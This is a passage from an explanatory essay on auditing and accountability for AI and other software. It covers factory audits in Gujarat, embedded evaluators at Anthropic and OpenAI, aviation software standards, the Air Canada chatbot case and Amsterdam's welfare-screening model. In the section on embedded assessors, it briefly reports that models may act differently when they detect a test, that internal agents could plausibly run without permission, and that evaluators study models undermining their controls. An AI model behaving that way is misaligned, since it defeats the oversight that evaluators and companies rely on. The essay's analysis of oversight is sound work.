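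Factories under the new rules also polluted less. In a separate survey about six months after the last audit visit, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of the other factories. (A standard deviation measures how much readings typically vary.) The dirtiest factories improved the most. They faced the greatest risk from an honest report, since the regulator reserved its harshest penalties, including closure, for factories far above the limit.

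This is much stronger evidence than the face-analysis study. Assigning factories to the two groups at random makes it unlikely that the groups differed much at the start, and the researchers measured pollution itself as well as what the auditors reported. The main weakness is that they introduced all four changes together, so they could not separate the effect of assigning auditors at random from that of the fee or the surprise checks. They found some evidence that paying auditors for accuracy helped on its own, but it did not come from the randomised comparison.

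### What carries over to AI

Duflo and colleagues caution that their results may not apply in other industries or countries. The conflict of interest seems most likely to carry over, because an auditor of hiring software has much the same reason to please clients as a factory auditor does. The experiment also gives some reason to doubt the usual remedies, since Gujarat already had professional qualifications, compulsory rotation and the threat of losing a licence, and 29% of audits still contained false reports.

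New York could run a similar experiment fairly easily. The city could collect a fee from every employer that uses hiring software, assign auditors at random to half of them, and have a second auditor recalculate a fifth of the impact ratios from the original data. The calculation is simple, so two honest auditors with the same data should get the same answer.

This would be harder for the most advanced AI models. An inspector who measures a chimney's emissions has an agreed unit and a legal limit, but there is no settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that talk of "auditing" AI companies is premature because they don't make standardised claims about risk that anyone could clearly confirm or refute. Two honest assessors could therefore disagree about the same evidence, and a surprise visit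 by a third would not show which was right.

Random assignment also requires enough interchangeable auditors. Gujarat had many private audit firms, but only a few organisations can evaluate the most advanced models, and their staff often know people at the companies they assess. Unlike a factory chimney, a model may also behave differently when it detects a test.

Finally, the factories responded to a regulator that could close them. If an AI company can ignore an unfavourable report without consequences, a more accurate report may not change its behaviour.

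### Assessors inside Anthropic

Until recently, outside evaluators of advanced models often saw only the final version, shortly before its release. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception and similar behaviour, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that this is too late and too narrow. A model could cause harm inside the company long before the public can use it, and much depends on the company's own procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of the model. Apollo Research therefore wants evaluators to have the same access as employees.

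METR, a non-profit evaluator, had already tried a broader review in February and March 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models and to private information about how the companies used and monitored those models. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR concluded that AI agents inside these companies could plausibly start running without permission on a small scale, but could not have made such an operation very hard to stop.

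The companies could not block that report, but METR acknowledges other concessions. Any company could have withdrawn without the public knowing. METR also relies on good relationships with the companies, which affected how hard it pushed back when they wanted something removed. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. It writes that the pilot "was not designed to provide robust accountability".

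In October 2026, Anthropic went further and let six METR employees work in its offices, with company laptops and roughly the same access to internal tools as its own risk assessors. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes but can require it to remove information in certain categories, and that Anthropic decides what falls into them. The Ukrainian news report *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) lists customer data, legally privileged material and details of how Anthropic builds its models among the categories. METR may tell the public whether it thinks a removal was justified.

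METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI is speeding up the company's own research. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR was free to give its main conclusions about risk and published a list of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss.

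The earlier *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was subject to older terms that let Anthropic veto all of it, yet Anthropic removed nothing. However, the reviewers had based it only on an internal report and had seen much less that Anthropic would want to keep secret. METR knows far more because it has employee-like access, but the public has to take more of its conclusions on trust.

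METR has used its freedom to disagree with Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had in July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed a threshold meant to give early warning of danger.

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, doubts that METR is much of a check, arguing that it has too few staff, is too close to the company socially and has no authority that Anthropic couldn't take away. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared building that also hosts some of them. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) sets a narrower test of independence, under which evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company or depend on it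 financially.

Anthropic has compared the arrangement to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. Both kinds of examiner can see a great deal, but a bank can't ask its examiners to leave, and their regulator can penalise the bank. In Bovens's terms, METR can question Anthropic and judge it publicly, but someone else has to impose any consequences. In an older post, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR said it had not meant to claim that it was auditing anyone or providing meaningful oversight.

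### OpenAI's assessors and the White House accord

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November 2026, announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, each for a limited period and on an agreed subject. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months studying whether models try to undermine their own training or the controls on them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that a team will work on site for six weeks and review OpenAI's internal tests for problems such as deception and manipulation.

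The assessors publish their own findings, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication. Apollo Research negotiated the right to publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. Without that explanation, readers may take silence about a topic to mean that the assessors found no problem, when they may not have been allowed to examine it.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September to give outside evaluators "employee level" access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the pilot appears much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of assessors and topics but agrees that the programme falls short of the promise. Six people with a specific question may get further in four months than six who can look at anything,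 but a narrow scope also lets the company steer them away from its weakest areas.

Anthropic and OpenAI are also among the AI companies that pledged, under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators. Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI presents its pilot as meeting its commitments under the accord, and finds that plausible.

Anthropic describes the accord's pledge as one to "partner with" auditors or evaluators, which suggests that each company will choose its own. That arrangement caused trouble in Gujarat. Governments could instead pay for the assessors or assign them. According to EconoTimes, Anthropic aims to publish a proposal by 15 December on how governments could support embedded evaluators, including how to fund them and protect their independence.

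So far, the clearest effect of these assessments has been on documents. When METR (2026) reviewed an Anthropic risk report from February, it found one conclusion inadequately supported and expected the company to update the public version. A more accurate report helps anyone who relies on it, but the models and their safeguards may not have changed. OpenAI's pilots began too recently to have shown any effect.

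Companies and assessors could start measuring the effects of audits now. For each problem an assessor finds, they could publish when the company learned of it, what the company changed and whether a different assessor could still reproduce the problem three months later. There are too few leading AI companies for an experiment like the one in Gujarat, but a single company may use AI agents in hundreds of internal projects. It could let assessors examine a random selection of projects first, then compare how often agents broke the rules in those projects and in those not yet examined.

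## Can an AI system be trustworthy without these practices?

An AI system can behave well without documentation, tests, logs or audits, but people will seldom have good reason to trust it. A court can sometimes hold its makers to account without such records, mainly when the harm is easy to see and prove.

The claim that these practices are necessary for trustworthy AI can mean three different things:

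- No system can be trustworthy without them.
- Nobody can have good reason to trust a system without them.
- No forum can hold a system's makers to account without them.

A practice is necessary for a result if the result never happens without it, sufficient if the result always follows, and useful if it makes the result more likely. A smoke alarm is useful for surviving a fire, but some people survive without one and others die despite having one. The Gujarat experiment showed that better audits are useful for reducing pollution. It could not show that they are necessary, because a factory can run cleanly no matter who audits it.

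### Good behaviour without records

Suppose two lenders run identical copies of a loan model. The first has complete records, while the second bought its copy from a company that went bankrupt and lost the records. Both copies give every applicant the same score, so if one is trustworthy, the other is too. The strictest version of the claim, that no AI system can be trustworthy without these practices, is therefore false.

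The practices affect a system's behaviour through what people do with them. A test helps if an engineer fixes the fault it reveals, and a description of the training data helps when someone has to retrain the model. The second lender could run into trouble as soon as its applicants change. The practical question is whether teams could regularly build good systems, and keep them good, without these practices.

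No experiment has tested whether an AI system can be trustworthy without these practices. The longest relevant experience comes from safety-critical software, whose developers have followed documented processes for decades.

### What aviation's safety record proves

Since 1992, makers of civil aircraft software have followed the standard DO-178B and later its successor, DO-178C. The standard sets objectives for the development process, such as reviewing requirements, tracing them to the code and testing the code against them. Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, count 71 objectives for software whose failure could be catastrophic and 26 for software at the fourth most critical level.

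Daniels (2014), in *The Efficacy of DO-178B*, noted that more than 22,000 certified jets were in service and that nobody had attributed the loss of an aircraft in passenger service to software failure. This record looks excellent, but Daniels knew of no public data on how well the standard worked or which parts of it mattered.

In *Planning the Unplanned Experiment*, Graydon and Holloway are unconvinced that aviation's good safety record shows its software standard works. The record may instead be due to careful developers, who both follow the standard and write safe software. Nobody has properly measured the correlation between following the standard and safety, because serious accidents are rare, assessors apply the standard differently, and companies are reluctant to release their fault records. Several participants in a 2014 workshop on the subject thought the best teams would keep building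 safe software if the standards disappeared. If so, those teams don't need the standards, although they would presumably keep many of the practices.

The National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) describes a study of software certified at the standard's top two levels, which found no discernible difference in the remaining faults, many of which were serious. The main extra requirement at the top level is a demanding form of test coverage. In a survey that the Council cites, 59% of respondents said such testing rarely revealed errors and 12% said it never did. These findings count against one expensive practice, but the study did not compare certified software with software built to no standard at all.

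A system that has been through a security evaluation can have more critical vulnerabilities than one that hasn't. Microsoft put Windows 2000 through an evaluation under the Common Criteria, an international scheme in which evaluators of ordinary commercial products mostly review documents and test results. The evaluation cost many millions of dollars and continued for about three years after the product's release. While developing Windows Server 2003, Microsoft analysed likely attacks and ran tools that look for errors in code. The newer system had about half Windows 2000's rate of critical vulnerabilities before anyone had evaluated it.

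The comparison suggests that finding and fixing faults in the code does more good than producing documents for an evaluator. However, one member of the Council's committee had taken part in the work at Microsoft, and a newer product may be better for other reasons.

Software can also meet its requirements and still be dangerous. DO-178C covers whether software meets its requirements and leaves the safety of those requirements to other standards. Daniels (2020) wrote that several fatal accidents, including the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, involved software that did what its requirements specified. *The Boeing 737 MAX Accidents* (Daniels, 2020) gives the death tolls as 189 in October 2018 and 157 in March 2019. Earnest's model for new student loans allegedly copied arbitrary past decisions. If so, it too could have met its requirements and still caused harm.

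None of this proves that the standards don't work. In *Standards and Reform*, Ladkin (2015) argues against limiting standards to procedures with proven benefits. He points out that this rule would remove risk analysis from every safety standard, since he knows of no case in which anyone developed a system with and without it and compared the results. Daniels also warns that if nobody knows why a standard works, a company that drops part of it to save money could drop the part that makes it work.

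To learn more, Daniels suggests having teams verify existing open-source software to different levels of the standard and comparing the defects they find with the effort they spend. Another comparison will soon be possible in the EU, because the AI Act exempts older high-risk systems, which will remain on sale beside new ones that must comply. Authorities could collect incident reports on both groups and compare them, although older systems will differ in other ways too.

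### Why engineers rely on evidence about the process

Safety engineers argue more generally that evidence about the development process has to provide assurance that tests can't. Passing n tests without a failure only limits the failure rate to about 3/n, so no feasible number of tests can show that software meets the strictest targets. *The Use of Formal Methods*, a chapter on safety-related systems, gives this as part of the reason standards mostly regulate how people develop software.

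Rushby and colleagues show how it could do so. Let q be the probability that a program has no dangerous faults, and let p be the chance that a faulty program fails on any one use. The probability that the program survives n uses without failing is then:

q + (1 − q)(1 − p)^n

The first term covers a program with no faults, which never fails. The second covers a program that has a fault but happens not to fail in n uses. The table shows the result for an imaginary program that would fail once in 1,000 uses if it were faulty.

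| Uses | Chance of no failure if the program is certainly faulty | Chance of no failure if it is 90% likely to be fault-free |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90.5% | 99.0% |
| 1,000 | 36.8% | 93.7% |
| 10,000 | 0.005% | 90.0% |

With enough use, a faulty program will almost certainly fail. But if good engineering justifies 90% confidence that a program has no faults, the chance that it runs without failing is at least 90%, however long it runs. Certifiers would want a higher figure for an aircraft, perhaps 99%.

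A period of use without failures then provides some protection in case the program does have a fault. A manufacturer may make only about 1,000 test flights before certification, while Airbus's A320 family had made over 62 million flights by 2014. Rushby and colleagues suggest that certifiers in effect approve a small fleet for the first few months, and that its safe operation justifies a larger fleet for the next few months.

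The weak point is the value of q, because nobody knows how much confidence a given set of practices justifies. Rushby and colleagues propose asking certifiers to imagine 100 systems that met certain objectives and estimate how many would ever fail. They present their account as a theory to test.

The argument also applies poorly to a learned model. Everyone expects a loan model to make some mistakes, so the probability that it makes none is practically zero and the guaranteed minimum disappears. The argument works better for specific claims about the ordinary code around the model, such as that it never shows one applicant's file to another. For the model itself, process evidence has a more modest role, such as showing whether the people in the test data resembled the people the model is now used to assess.

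### Can a good record take the place of process?

Reliabilism is the philosophical view that a belief can be justified because it comes from a process that usually gives true results, even if the believer can't explain the process. For example, people trust their eyesight without knowing how the retina works. In *Grounds for Trust* (2018), Juan Durán and Nico Formanek applied this idea to computer simulations too complex for anyone to follow step by step. If the same reasoning holds for AI, a long record of success could justify trust in a system that nobody understands.

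Some safety engineers accept a version of this. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (Daniels and Tudor, 2022) describes an annex to IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronics. Under the annex, existing software that runs continuously needs three million hours without failure to meet the lowest safety level at 95% confidence. A thousand copies could accumulate that in about four months. The highest level needs three billion hours.

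Daniels and Tudor think such records can mislead. They imagine a program that mishandles 29 February. If it started on 1 March 2016, it would have run for 35,040 hours without failing by the end of 28 February 2020. The 3/n rule would put its failure rate at no more than about one in 11,700 hours, yet the program would fail the next day. Running a thousand copies for a shorter time would not have revealed the fault unless one of them had reached 29 February.

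A record also applies only to one version of a program in one setting. Daniels and Tudor insist that the count start again after a change, unless someone can justify keeping the old data. They also require an effective system for observing and recording faults. If an AI supplier replaces its model every few months, a customer's five years of good experience may be weak evidence about the current version.

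Anyone who uses a good record as a reason to trust a system must know which version produced it, under what conditions, and whether anyone would have noticed a failure. This requires version control, monitoring and some kind of log. Durán and Formanek's grounds for trusting a simulation include checking and testing it, as well as its past successes. Under reliabilism, therefore, people can trust a model without understanding how it works, but they still need evidence of how well it works.

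The evidence can come from outside the company. Gender Shades measured the accuracy of face-analysis products without access to their code or training data. But outsiders can do this only when they can find out the right answers. Repayment records can't show whether the applicants a lender refused would have repaid, so even decades of profitable lending would not give outsiders good reason to trust those refusals.

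### The airline and its chatbot

Nian and colleagues make the strongest claim about accountability, that "no agent system can be accountable without auditability". By their definition, accountability becomes possible when an auditor can determine compliance and responsibility from the system's record alone, but in practice accountability forums also use other evidence.

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case decided by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, a customer had relied on wrong information from the airline's chatbot. In November 2022, after a grandmother's death, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved relatives. It answered that customers who had already travelled could apply for the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Moffatt bought two flights at full price and applied in time, but Air Canada refused because its policy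 did not allow applications after travel.

Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and held the airline responsible for everything on its website. It awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

The tribunal needed almost no engineering evidence to hold Air Canada responsible. The airline didn't tell the tribunal what kind of chatbot it was, and the decision mentions no logs, test results or software version. *A Word of Caution*, a commentary by the law firm McMillan, notes that it isn't clear from the decision whether the chatbot used AI at all. Moffatt's screenshot showed what the chatbot had said, and the airline's web page showed that this was wrong. No one had to trace the mistake to a particular engineer or piece of code for the company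 to be legally responsible.

Moffatt claimed negligent misrepresentation, which requires a lack of reasonable care. The tribunal found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care, without examining how it had built or tested the chatbot. The airline did not explain why customers should trust its bereavement travel page more than its chatbot, or why they should have to check one against the other. A record of regularly testing the chatbot against the fare policy might have helped the airline argue that it had taken reasonable care.

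Missing evidence did count against Air Canada on other points. Its contract defence failed because it didn't produce the terms it relied on. It also disputed the size of the loss without providing evidence of the bereavement fare, so the tribunal inferred that it had no evidence of a different fare and accepted the customer's figure. The tribunal drew no such inference from the lack of information about the chatbot, so the decision does not establish that companies without logs will lose.

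This case shows that accountability, at least in Bovens's sense, does not always require an auditable system. The airline had to answer to a forum, which judged its answer and made it pay. But it would be a mistake to draw much broader conclusions from the case. The legal scholar Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, called it a low-level decision that analysed the problem rather superficially.

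### What liability misses

Some people conclude that the law should focus on outcomes. If companies have to pay for the harm their systems do, they have a reason to adopt whatever practices prevent it, and officials don't have to decide which practices those are. Strict liability, under which a company pays whether or not it was careless, would go further than the Air Canada decision, and no one would need to examine the company's conduct.

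This works only when the person harmed can prove it. Moffatt knew that the chatbot had been wrong, had a screenshot of its answer and could calculate the loss. The graduate who applied to Earnest would have none of these, and would need someone with access to the lender's records to find out whether the model had treated applicants unequally.

Small claims also give companies little incentive to prevent mistakes. Suppose a chatbot costs each of 100 customers $650, and only one successfully claims the money back. The company pays an average of $6.50 per customer harmed, which may be less than the cost of preventing the mistake. A regulator could impose a larger penalty, but it would first have to identify the other 99 customers.

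Paying one customer doesn't correct the system either. Before the case, an Air Canada employee admitted that the chatbot's words were misleading and said the airline had noted the problem so it could update the chatbot. The airline would have needed a record of the chatbot's conversations to find out how many other customers had received the same answer.

A weaker version of Nian and colleagues' claim is still consistent with the case. A forum needs reliable evidence of what a system did, but that evidence can come from a customer, a witness or an outside test. If only the company can keep that evidence, its records are necessary in practice, unless the law treats missing records as a fault in itself.

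### Amsterdam follows the advice

Smart Check, a model for screening welfare applications, is relevant to whether these practices are sufficient. The city of Amsterdam wanted to use it to choose which applications to investigate, with fewer investigations overall and less bias. *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), republished by the Pulitzer Center, reports an investigation by MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw, which obtained several versions of the model from the city.

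The city took many of the precautions that guides recommend. It chose a type of model whose workings people can follow. The model used 15 characteristics, such as an applicant's assets and earlier benefits, but not gender, nationality or age. The city assessed the effects on privacy and human rights, consulted outside experts and welfare recipients, and tested the model for bias.

Amsterdam also had to decide what "fair" meant. The figures below, from Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, compare how the first version of the algorithm treated applicants with and without Dutch nationality.

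| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share of applicants with nothing to investigate who were flagged | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model disadvantaged non-Dutch applicants by the first three measures and Dutch applicants by the last, since a flag on a Dutch applicant was more likely to be a mistake. When groups differ in how often their applications need investigation, improving one measure can worsen another. The city chose to equalise the share of all applicants in each group who were wrongly flagged, because investigators can demand bank statements and visit people's homes, and it wanted to spread that burden evenly.

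Engineers then corrected the model by changing the weight each past case had in training. For example, they gave less weight to applicants with a non-Western nationality whose applications had needed investigation. The gap between Western and non-Western applicants almost disappeared, and internal tests suggested that the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers.

In a 2023 pilot, the city ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the corrected model. It now wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones. It also led to more investigations instead of fewer, and was hardly better than caseworkers at finding the applications that needed investigation. The city announced in November that it was ending the project.

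Chance could explain part of the new bias. Suppose half the applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men. If the rate for women was 22% higher, the model wrongly flagged about 98 women and 80 men. Even if the model were equally likely to wrongly flag men and women, a gap at least that large in either direction would arise by chance about 15% of the time. The project's manager wanted roughly another year of testing, but the team was testing on real applicants and could not rule out discrimination.

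### Did the practices fail or work?

The precautions were not sufficient to produce a fair and effective model. But tests of the model's actual results revealed bias in the first round, before the model affected any applicants, and more bias in the pilot, before the city adopted it permanently. Rotterdam used a similar model without ever testing whether it flagged vulnerable groups disproportionately, and suspended it after journalists found bias.

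Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* describes Amsterdam as having followed all the advice in the responsible-AI playbook. This seems too generous, because when the city reran parts of its analysis for the journalists, it could not recreate its split of the data into training and test sets. Versioning the data and scripts, the third most widely adopted practice in the 2020 survey by Serban and colleagues, would have prevented this.

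The city also seems to have set the threshold for a flag too low. More than half the past cases in the training data had warranted investigation, while caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. Lighthouse Reports thinks a higher threshold could easily have reduced the number of flags, but finds the reversal of the bias harder to explain. The city had not checked for bias against parents either, and the journalists found that the model wrongly flagged parents more often.

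In March 2022, the Participation Council, a committee of 15 benefit recipients, advocates and others, asked the city to stop. Its objection was more basic: it argued that screening everyone was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. Testing the model could not resolve this objection, because even a perfectly even-handed system might be an unjustified intrusion. Hans de Zwart, an informal adviser to the city, thought the city had used every tool available on "something that is fundamentally a bad idea".

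Others question whether stopping helped applicants. The city went back to screening by caseworkers, whom its own analysis had found more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. It promised a report on human bias but has postponed it several times. The tests may therefore have prevented one unfair process but left another in place. Hilde Weerts argues in Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won’t fix algorithmic discrimination* that people can establish discrimination only after it has occurred, and that preventing fraud in the first place might be better.

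### Openness without power

Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford argued in *Seeing without Knowing* (2018) that looking inside a system isn't enough to hold anyone to account. People may not understand what they see, the important facts may be hidden among trivial ones, and those who find a problem may have no power to act on it.

Amsterdam illustrates the last point. The Participation Council saw the plans early and persuaded the city to use fewer variables and leave out age, but could not stop the pilot. Elected councillors learned of the project only in the month the pilot was due to start. Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, decided to end the pilot, and said he would have found a biased algorithm very difficult to justify.

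Public information can also stay wrong for years. The *Researchworthiness* entry in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register lists Smart Check as out of use. Yet the entry, last changed in September 2025, still describes the model as treating groups more equally than the existing process and judging applications better than staff. It omits the pilot's contrary results.

These are good objections to merely publishing information, but weaker ones to auditability, which does not require a system to be transparent, as Verma and colleagues point out. In Amsterdam, privacy law prevented the city from sharing applicants' records, so the journalists wrote their own tests, and city staff ran them on the real data and gave them only the totals. The journalists had to trust the city not to falsify the results, but they found bias against parents without seeing anyone's file.

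### What small firms can afford

Much of the cost of these practices doesn't depend on how many customers a company has. If documentation and testing cost €100,000 a year, that would be 10% of revenue for a firm that earns €1 million and 0.01% for one that earns €1 billion. Strict requirements could therefore leave the market to large companies, whose systems aren't necessarily better.

Experience with older standards makes this a serious concern. In the survey that the National Research Council cites, 75% of respondents called the cost and time of aviation's strictest coverage testing substantial or nearly prohibitive. Graydon and Holloway mention that a standard might improve safety by keeping incompetent developers out of the market. But an expensive standard will also keep out competent developers who can't afford it.

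Amsterdam estimates that it spent about €500,000 on Smart Check, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte. The city had hoped to save €2.4 million a year, so the investment would have been reasonable if the model had worked. A small company would find it much harder to spend that much only to learn that it should abandon its product.

However, lowering the requirements for small firms doesn't prevent the harm their mistakes cause. If a lender can't afford to check whether its model wrongly refuses people, the applicants bear that harm. It makes more sense to base the requirements on how much harm a system could do, as the AI Act partly does, and to make compliance cheaper. Several small lenders that buy the same model could share the cost of testing it, as long as each also checked the results for its own applicants. Recording the inputs, model version and reason for each refusal should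 cost much less than a programme like Amsterdam's, and would give a refused applicant's lawyer evidence for challenging the decision.
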